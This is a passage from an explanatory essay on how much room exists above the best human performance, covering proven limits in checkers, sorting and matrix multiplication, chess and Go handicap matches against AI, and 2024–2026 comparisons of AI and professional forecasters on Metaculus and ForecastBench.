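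Harder questions can extend a test of mathematics, but they don't help where human opinion defines the right answer. A sentence means what people take it to mean, so a machine that interpreted an ordinary sentence differently from everyone else would be wrong. Cunningham makes the same point about moderating online content, where companies often define the correct decision as the majority vote of their paid raters. An AI can match that vote more consistently than any single rater, but it can't be more accurate than the vote.

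## How far the best play lies above the best humans in games and solved problems

In a few games and computing problems, researchers have proved what the best possible result is, so we can see how close people came to it. Checkers is the best-known example. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, too many to examine them all, so the team worked backwards from the end of the game and recorded the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. Then they searched forwards from the start, but only far enough to show that each side could always avoid losing.

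The best human checkers player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to perfect. He lost only a handful of games in more than forty years. In his 1992 match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. An opponent that won the same two games as Chinook and drew the other 37 would have scored just 53%. A perfect opponent might have scored higher by setting Tinsley harder problems than Chinook did, but not by much.

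### Sorting and error-correcting codes

We can calculate a limit on how efficiently any method can sort a short list. Suppose we want to put five items in order by comparing two at a time. They could be in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2^6 = 64 orders, and no method can always sort the list in six comparisons.

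Seven comparisons are enough to sort five items. The first two each order a pair, and the third compares the larger items of the two pairs. Three items are then in order, and the fourth is known to be smaller than the largest of them. Two more comparisons place the fifth item among the three, and the last two place the fourth. An AI could make each comparison faster, but it couldn't guarantee a correct order with fewer.

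Counting arguments of this kind can set the ceiling too high. For twelve items, counting the possible orders leaves open the possibility of sorting them with 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that 30 are necessary. Someone who knew only the counting argument would have thought a 30-comparison method might still be improved.

Engineers have come almost as close to the theoretical limit in error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code that, in simulations, came within 0.04 decibels of Shannon's limit. It needed only about 0.9% more signal power than the theoretical minimum, so a better code could barely improve on it at that task. But the code worked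 on blocks of about ten million bits, and different limits apply to short messages and fast decoding.

### Matrix multiplication

Until November 2026, nobody knew how much matrix multiplication could still be improved. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven. His method also works when each entry is a block of numbers, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the work grows as n^2.81.

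The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

AI's early improvements to matrix multiplication were small. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. Its method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the best known exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

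OpenAI then reduced it to 9/4 within about two months, using polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes *a*² multiplications if done term by term, but it can be done with 2*a* − 1. A polynomial of limited degree is determined by its values at enough points, so one can evaluate both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the values at each point and reconstruct the product. OpenAI's proof turns polynomial multiplications into matrix multiplications in a way that keeps part of this saving.

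Human mathematicians soon reworked the proof. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit algorithm. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it from the complex numbers to every field (any number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give anything below 9/4, but left open whether a different approach could.

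On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can beat 9/4. Maier explains that if an algorithm did, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such algorithm exists. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate checking programs on 5 December.

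With the ceiling known, we can grade the earlier methods. The largest possible improvement on the textbook exponent is 3 − 2.25 = 0.75.

| Date | Best known exponent | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1969, Strassen | 2.807 | 25.7% |
| 2025, before AlphaEvolve's contribution | 2.371339 | 83.8% |
| August 2026, with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 83.8% |
| September 2026, OpenAI (complex numbers) | below 2.258 | 98.9% |
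| October 2026, OpenAI | 2.25 | 100% |

If the exponent had been 2, as many expected, the methods of 2025 would have achieved only 63% of the possible improvement. Experts had therefore overestimated how much improvement was possible, but still missed a large one. The result does not affect practical computing, because the exponent describes how the amount of computation grows for extremely large matrices.

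The best possible method is still unknown for most matrix sizes. OpenAI's paper also states that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, though the Lean proof doesn't cover this formula. For 4 × 4 matrices the formula gives a minimum of 12, while AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 multiplications. Researchers are narrowing such gaps from both sides. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reduced the best known counts for more sizes, and *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026) used AI to raise the proven minimum for some products of narrow matrices.

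### Chess ratings and draws

Chess has no proven ceiling, so we can only measure how far programs have moved ahead of people. The lead was small at first. Steve Newman recalls that IBM's Deep Blue, using 480 custom chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, three draws and a loss. That score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points on the Elo scale.

The best chess programs are now rated roughly 800 points above the best human, which implies an expected score of about 99%. Magnus Carlsen's rating has been around 2,840 in recent years, after peaking at 2,882 in 2014. *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish* gives ratings of 3,639 for Stockfish and 3,623 for Leela Chess Zero in an older season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, and both programs have improved since. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs.

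Draws make it hard to see how much better a chess program could become. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes an earlier championship match in which Stockfish beat Leela by 23 wins to 16, with the other 61 games drawn. The final score of 53.5 to 46.5 corresponds to a difference of only about 24 rating points.

Nearly all experts believe that chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it for chess. If they are right and a program can draw 95% of its games against a perfect player, the perfect player scores 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 52.5%, a lead of just 17 Elo points. If the program could draw only half its games, the lead would be 191 points. We don't know which figure is closer to the truth for Stockfish, since two programs may draw with each other simply because neither can punish the other's mistakes.

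### Handicap matches against grandmasters

A handicap gets around this problem by making the stronger player start at a disadvantage. In 2007 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several chess programs, set out to make the program Rybka strong enough to give a grandmaster a pawn and the first move. Kaufman reports in *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* that Rybka reached that level. By 2015 the program Komodo was starting games against a grandmaster two pawns down, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015). A knight was still too large a handicap, and the grandmaster David Smerdon describes beating Komodo with that advantage in *Knight Slays Dragon*.

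Leela's results since then suggest that starting without a knight is a modest handicap for it, at least in fast games. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds per move.

| Leela starts without | Time control | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana | 94% of 9 games |
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Awonder Liang | 80% of 10 games |
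| A knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman | 83% of 18 games |
| A knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin | 44% of 8 games |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players with an average rating of about 2,170 | 71% of 31 games |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 points |
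| A queen | 3 min | Jaan Ehlvest | 75% of 4 games |

Everyone in the table except the 17 players is a grandmaster. Caruana's result comes from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and Lenderman's from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also lost to Leela by 14 to 2 when he had an extra knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when he had an extra rook. He drew a match of even faster games when he had an extra queen, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

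People do much better when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang, playing with an extra knight, won none of his ten games at 3 min + 2 s, but won one and drew three of his other four. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player far more than the player who gave up the piece. A grandmaster with an extra knight already has a winning position and mainly needs time to check for traps.

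According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela performed like a player rated 2,321 in the slow games with an extra rook, held in Jerusalem in November 2025, compared with 2,909 in blitz games with the same handicap. The usual gap in quality between blitz and slow chess is about 500 points, so the handicap seems to widen it slightly. The Jerusalem results are more reliable than those from most online games because the players competed for prize money and the organisers ruled out cheating. Many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings, and Leela was playing up to twelve of them at once at blitz speed.

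Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2,700, managed it. He had a losing record on his first day.

### Is the lead 2.4 pawns?

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander puts the best chess programs' lead over top humans at 2.4 pawns. He rounds it up to three because he sees no sign that the lead has stopped growing, and uses chess to estimate how much room for improvement remains in forecasting.

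We can check this against Kaufman's estimates from the Jerusalem event. He values a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at about 4 and a queen at about 8. He thinks that in slow games Leela would break even without a rook against a player rated about 2,400, and without a knight against one rated about 2,600. That makes each pawn worth about 200 rating points. If the same rate continued, Leela would break even with a handicap of 2.4 pawns against a player rated 2,720, and 2 pawns against one rated 2,800.

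Alexander's figure is therefore about right for the world's best players in slow chess, although Kaufman's estimates depend on few games and some guesswork. The figure is much too low for blitz. Leela scored 75% against top-50 grandmasters after giving up a rook, and only Xiong beat it when it gave up a queen for a knight, a net loss of about 5 pawns on Kaufman's scale.

Leela won three of its four games against Ehlvest, a former world number five, after giving up a queen. In a footnote, Alexander mentions that the AI model Fable seemed convinced that no AI could ever win this way. Leela's wins came in three-minute games, and no similar result exists for slow games against a top grandmaster, who might well be safe with an extra queen and hours to think.

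### Perfect play and exploiting mistakes

Perfect play guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent, but it isn't always the best way to beat a person. Imagine two programs that both play chess perfectly. Five times in each game, they have to choose between moves that all keep the position drawn. A human finds the saving reply to Program A's moves 90% of the time, but to Program B's only 60% of the time.

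Against program A, the human survives all five moments in 59% of games (0.9^5 = 0.59), so A scores about 70%. Against program B, the human survives in only 8% of games, so B scores about 96%. That makes B about 400 Elo points stronger than A against people, although both would draw every game with a perfect opponent. A program's lead over people can therefore keep growing after its moves have become perfect.

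Perfect play helps even less when a program starts a knight down. The position is almost certainly lost. If so, every legal move loses against a perfect opponent, and perfect play gives no reason to prefer one over another. To have a chance against a human, the program has to choose moves that people find hard to answer.

Leela improved at handicap games in this way. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes a program evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. They later trained neural networks specifically for games with a missing piece, and these were much stronger. Kaufman expects handicap play to keep improving much faster than ordinary chess can.

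In Jerusalem, Leela won by keeping positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's analysis. No player with an extra rook beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with an accuracy over 90%.

The method depends on judging the opponent's strength correctly. Leela's settings treated opponents as strong enough to score 50% with the handicap, so it often allowed an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost. Leela's performance rating was therefore higher against the titled players, at 2,417, than against the whole field.

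A figure like 2.4 pawns therefore shows roughly how much people give away to an opponent that is trying to confuse them. They would probably give away less to a perfect player that chose at random among equally good moves.

### Go

In Go, the weaker player receives a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game starts. Each extra stone is worth around 14 points on a board with 361 points. Before strong programs existed, professionals guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018 the Tencent program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. The best programs are now probably two or three stones stronger than the best professionals, though there have been too few serious handicap matches to say exactly.

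DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, chose the same move as human professionals only about half the time. *A ceiling for human expertise* infers that even the best professionals make suboptimal moves at least half the time. It extends this conclusion to other fields, arguing that Go's simple rules and quick feedback make it unusually easy to master.

That inference is too strong, because two players can choose different moves without either making a mistake. If every position had two best moves and each player picked one at random, they would disagree half the time and both play perfectly. Human experts also disagree with each other. An earlier DeepMind network, trained to predict the moves of strong human players, predicted only 57% of them correctly. The programs' victories prove that professionals make mistakes, but we can't infer from the rate of disagreement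 how many they make or how serious they are.

Very strong Go programs have lost to amateurs who used unusual strategies, so strong play against normal opponents doesn't guarantee strong play against everyone.

### What leaves room above the best humans

A large number of positions usually helps a machine, because people can't memorise or check them all. Chess has around 10^44 positions and Go around 10^170, compared with about 5 × 10^20 in checkers. But a large game can have a simple solution. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and a short calculation finds a winning move whenever one exists. Anyone who learns the calculation can play perfectly, even if the piles contain billions of objects.

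When the best move depends on what will happen many turns later, a player who sees further has an advantage, and no short rule can replace the search. Long games also give small weaknesses more chances to matter. A player who has a 1% chance of making a losing mistake on each move will make at least one in 33% of 40-move games. If the chance is 0.1%, the figure falls to 4%. In a five-move game, the same two players would make a losing mistake about 5% and 0.5% of the time, a much smaller difference.

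Luck limits the lead that even a perfect player can have in a single game. Suppose the dice alone decide 80% of games, and the better player wins the rest. That player wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of games, a lead of only about 70 Elo points. In a match of 100 games, however, the better player would win more than half the games about 97% of the time.

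## Can anyone forecast world events much better than the best forecasters?

Since 2024, AI systems have competed with some of the best human forecasters on the same questions, before the answers were known. The results are the most direct test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. Nobody can find out how much of the result of an election or a war was luck by replaying it a hundred times, as players can with backgammon.

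Daniel Reeves and Scott Alexander both expect AI to surpass people in many fields, but they disagree about forecasting. Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better than them.

### Football games and film revenue

Reeves bases his view on *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), a study he published with three colleagues at Yahoo. The study used thousands of sporting and film events to compare polls and simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. According to Sharad Goel's summary on Messy Matters, also titled *Prediction Without Markets*, earlier research had mostly ranked the methods and had paid much less attention to how large the differences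 were.

Goel and his co-authors found that markets beat simpler methods by small margins. The Las Vegas betting market for professional football beat a poll by 1% and a basic statistical model by 3%. The model used which team was playing at home and each team's record of wins and losses. For film revenue, the market did about 6% better than a simple model that used the number of screens showing the film and how often people searched for it on Google.

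If people with money at stake can hardly improve on a formula with two or three inputs, perhaps little of the remaining error is avoidable. Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He thinks nobody can do much better than giving the stronger of two good teams a 60% chance. If 60% is the true probability, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

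### Why football may be a special case

Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, because few people would watch a sport in which the tallest athlete always won. Salary caps and drafts even out the teams, which leaves little to predict.

He also points out that the market's advantage looks larger when compared with the benefit of knowing how good the two teams were. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on home advantage reduced its error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4.

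A 3% improvement in Brier score can remove most of the avoidable error or very little of it, depending on how much error is irreducible. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.216 and a market has 0.210, which is about 3% better. The market has removed 86% of the model's avoidable error if the irreducible error is 0.209, but only 9% if it is 0.150.

Goel and his co-authors had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They repeated the comparison on the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record played a team with a losing one. The two betting markets had typical errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the model that used the teams' records, so the markets' advantage stayed small even when the teams were unequal. Alexander also had Claude repeat the study with recent sports bets. Claude reported almost the same result, but Alexander couldn't follow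 its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it.

His defence of the film markets is less convincing. He thinks a 6% improvement is more impressive because the study measured revenue on a logarithmic scale. But if a model's forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 2, reducing the logarithmic error by 6% only lowers that factor to 1.92. He is more convincing when he says that the number of screens already distinguishes a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster, so the market has less to add.

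Alexander's best evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about geopolitics. Sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13, so they removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports data suggest is possible.

We can translate these figures into typical probabilities. If a forecaster knows the true probability p, the improvement over always saying 50% is

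0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)².

An improvement of 0.04 corresponds to events with a probability of 70%, and 0.13 to about 86%. We therefore can't use football to estimate the ceiling for geopolitics, where many questions have probabilities much further from 50%.

However, some of those questions are easy. Almost anyone could say that the United States probably won't bomb Canada next month. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions in one 2026 tournament was "no". Someone who knew only this and always gave "yes" a 33% chance would score about 0.22, which is 0.03 better than always saying 50%. The professionals score about 0.12, but their lead over guessing doesn't show how much lower a better forecaster could score.

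### Three estimates of the ceiling

Alexander estimates the ceiling on forecasting ability using Metaculus's scale for comparing forecasters. GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, and the average person both score 0. Answering 50% to every question scores about −20. A crowd's combined forecast scores 25, the best AI forecasters score 30, and professional forecasters score 35. Perfect foresight would score about 100. Samotsvety, which Alexander treats as the best human team, scores 50 by its own account, though a reviewer suggested 40 was more realistic.

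His lowest estimate, 56, assumes that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in Goel's study. The study measured accuracy by root-mean-squared error, which for probabilities is the square root of the Brier score. Reducing this error by 3% lowers the Brier score by about 6%, and reducing it by 6% lowers the score by about 12%.

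The middle estimate, 65, assumes that AI could beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals. Samotsvety's 50 is 15 points above the other professionals' 35, and adding another 15 gives 65.

Alexander bases his highest estimate, 85, on an analogy with chess. He assumes the best human players are about three pawns short of perfect play, and treats three pawns as three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then supposes that the best forecasters fall short of the ceiling in forecasting by three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

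To illustrate these scores, Alexander imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. He calculates the average probability an AI at each ceiling would give it. The last column of the table shows forecasts for individual questions that would produce that average.

| Basis of the estimate | Ceiling | Average forecast for events that happen | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
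| Markets compared with simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| Samotsvety compared with professionals | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| Chess programs compared with humans | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% |

An AI can raise the average forecast for events that happen from 50% to only 54% while changing individual forecasts by much more than 4 percentage points. Suppose the market puts many events at 50%, and an AI can tell that half of them have a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the likelier half, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54, although each of its forecasts differed from the market's by 14 percentage points.

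### Weak steps in the estimates

The middle estimate depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. If the reviewer is right and Samotsvety scores 40, it is only 5 points ahead of the professionals. Adding another 5 gives a ceiling of 45, not 65.

The estimate from chess is the weakest. Larry Kaufman estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points in slow chess, so three pawns are worth 600. Magnus Carlsen is about 340 points above a typical grandmaster, rated around 2,500, so three pawns are worth less than twice that difference, not three times. Alexander's round figures also don't give exactly 85. Three times 15 is 45, and adding that to Samotsvety's 50 gives 95. With the reviewer's figure of 40, the same calculation gives 55.

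Some of Alexander's early readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well because a program can practise against itself millions of times. He answered that this affects how hard it is to build a strong forecaster, not how far people are from the best possible forecast. That is fair, but a bigger difference remains. Everything that determines the best chess move is on the board, whereas an election may depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet. Even if people play chess three pawns below perfection, we can't infer from that how much of their forecasting error is avoidable.

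Each of the three calculations takes the size of a past improvement and assumes that another of the same size is possible. None of them measures how unpredictable world events are. Alexander acknowledges that he guessed some of the scores using rough arithmetic, partly with AI's help, and that the true gain could be completely different if AI turns out much better or worse than past technologies.

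### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus has run six contests between a team of human professionals and a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots. The human team usually has ten members, chosen by Metaculus for their record on the site. In the spring 2026 contest, the humans had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the humans' forecasts or discussion. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their results on separate questions, so that they couldn't qualify through lucky answers in the contest. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

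If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / humans' probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that the two teams gave to "no". Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots would score −20 if they gave a 41% chance to an event that happened and the humans gave it 50%. They would score −1.25 if they gave it 49.4%.

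The first five rows of the table come from Metaculus and the last from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
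| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which means a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good.

The bots showed no clear progress against the humans in the first four contests, and then almost caught up. In spring 2026 the humans did better on 64% of the questions, according to Metaculus, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored 3.5 on questions with numerical answers and −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, though both samples were small.

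Individual humans still have a slight advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Adding weaker bots to a team lowered its summer score, from −0.26 for the ten best bots to −12.08 for all 274.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions each season. One finished third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer competition and bots held five of the top ten places. Robert de Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that makes such bots. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thinks they are close, though he regards tournament results like these as more like exhibition matches than strict tests of bots against humans.

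### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also suggests that AI has caught up. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. According to Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute extended this trend and predicted that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

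AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a few months before the central date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was Cassi, which gathers recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

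In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although research has found that they do better in teams. The institute had planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. But the test favours the humans in one respect, because their score comes from the median of 39 people's forecasts and so benefits from averaging.

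Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. For questions taken from markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by submitting that price unchanged. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026. Always forecasting 50% would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100.

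| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Ordinary models forecast far better when they saw the market price, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices. Both seem to add a little to the market's forecast.

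The Metaculus contests are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench because the humans and bots answer the same questions in the same week, the humans can work as a team, and the bots can't see the humans' forecasts.

### Has progress slowed?

By December 2026, the best AI forecasters were roughly level with teams of professionals on typical forecasting-tournament questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes a little further, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He thinks general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. AI still hasn't shown a clear lead over a team of professionals, and it remains largely untested on less common questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

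The latest contests are too small to show whether progress has slowed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the recent rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month, or 3.6 points over a four-month season. The bot team's score rose by only 1 point between spring and summer, but both results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a true gain of 3.6 points or with no gain.

Even if AI keeps improving at 0.9 points a month, it will need nearly two years to go from the professionals' 35 to Alexander's lowest ceiling of 56, and more than four and a half years to reach 85. A forecaster at the lowest ceiling would be hard to recognise. If it forecast 64% or 36% when the market was at 50%, and its probabilities were correct, it would gain an average of about 4 points per question on Metaculus's formula, which is less than the summer contest's margin of error of about 6 points.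 Metaculus will therefore need several more seasons, or many more questions, to distinguish a plateau at the human level from a modest lead.

De Neufville gives a reason to expect further progress. Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from files Ethiopia's election board published for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. Few people would do this for a single forecast, so some of the error that looks irreducible to them may come from documents they never read. Bots still can't open some web pages that people can read, and fixing that should make them more accurate. But reading more can only remove error that comes from missing published information.

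### Tests on questions with known answers

Some researchers declared that AI had matched top forecasters before it did so in live contests. They had mostly used backtests, in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened and is supposed to use only information available beforehand. Backtests are quick because nobody has to wait for the events, but it is hard to keep the outcomes from the AI.

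When a model is tested on past events, it may have learned the outcomes during training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. Search engines can also return articles written or updated after the event. Even a few leaks can matter. Suppose an AI and a group of superforecasters would both score 0.111 in a fair test. If the AI finds the answers to 3% of the questions and gives those answers with certainty, its score improves to 0.108.

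*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), one of the most careful studies, tested a system developed at the investment firm Bridgewater on ForecastBench questions with known answers. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median was 0.111, but the difference was not significant. Metaculus reports that 1.65% of the system's search results contained leaks. Leaks don't necessarily explain the result, but the difference is too small to rule that out.

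Alur and colleagues also tested their system on 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, where it did slightly worse than the market. Combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so its forecasts contained information that the traders had missed. A live test, in which no answers could leak to the system, covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether the system or the traders were more accurate.

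Metaculus describes another backtest, in which a system by Phan and colleagues scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The system originally scored 0.0999 and beat the crowd only after the researchers applied a statistical correction for poor calibration, which they didn't apply to the crowd's forecasts. The system also had no advantage when someone else tested it on different questions.

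### When the human forecasters use AI

Human forecasters improve too, partly because they use AI. In an experiment with 991 people, which Metaculus cites, those helped by GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, forecast 24–28% more accurately. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, and Metaculus confirms that its professionals use language models.

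The recent contests therefore compare AI working alone with people who may have had AI's help. AI could tie with these people and still be better than people working without it. Suppose people would score 0.13 on their own, while the AI and people who use it both score 0.12. The contest would end in a tie, even though the AI's score was 8% better than people would get on their own.

Metaculus could test whether people still contribute anything by comparing each professional's final forecast with that of the AI they consulted. To measure how far AI has surpassed human judgement, it would have to ask some of the professionals to work without AI.

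### Is forecasting the exception?

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that if AI forecasters stay close to the human level, there might be something special about that level, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right about persuasion and research. He expected to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

Reeves thinks a plateau in forecasting wouldn't show that superintelligence is unlikely to matter much. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are generally near the limit, with chess as an exception. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception, and expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting in particular". In AGI Friday he compares their argument to predicting that AI won't beat people at Candy Land and concluding that superintelligence is unlikely to matter much. Candy Land is a children's board game with no decisions, so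 nobody can be better at it than anyone else. He limits his forecast to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might do better.

Forecasting clearly involves skill, since professionals score 35 on Alexander's scale and the average person scores 0. The comparison with Candy Land therefore exaggerates the role of luck. Backgammon is a closer comparison, because the better player has a real advantage but the dice limit its size.

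Reeves is right, however, that a plateau would be weak evidence about other fields. He, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect AI to stay close to the best human forecasters, so if it does, we will learn almost nothing about whether he or they are right about medicine or engineering. We already know from mathematics that AI doesn't stop at the human level in every field. A large and lasting AI lead in forecasting would be more informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as a field where they were confident that people had almost reached the limit.

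## How much the available data can reveal about weather, health and life outcomes

Experts may predict badly because the data don't contain the answer, or because people can't extract it. AI can outperform them by a wide margin only if the answer is in the data. The experts' poor predictions alone don't show which explanation is right.

Weather is a good place to start, since forecasters learn within days whether they were right and scientists have a theory of how far ahead anyone could forecast.

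### Why weather forecasts fade after about two weeks

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasts eventually become no better than the average for the time of year. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If the errors start at one eighth of the size that makes a forecast useless, they reach that size after three doublings, or 15 days.

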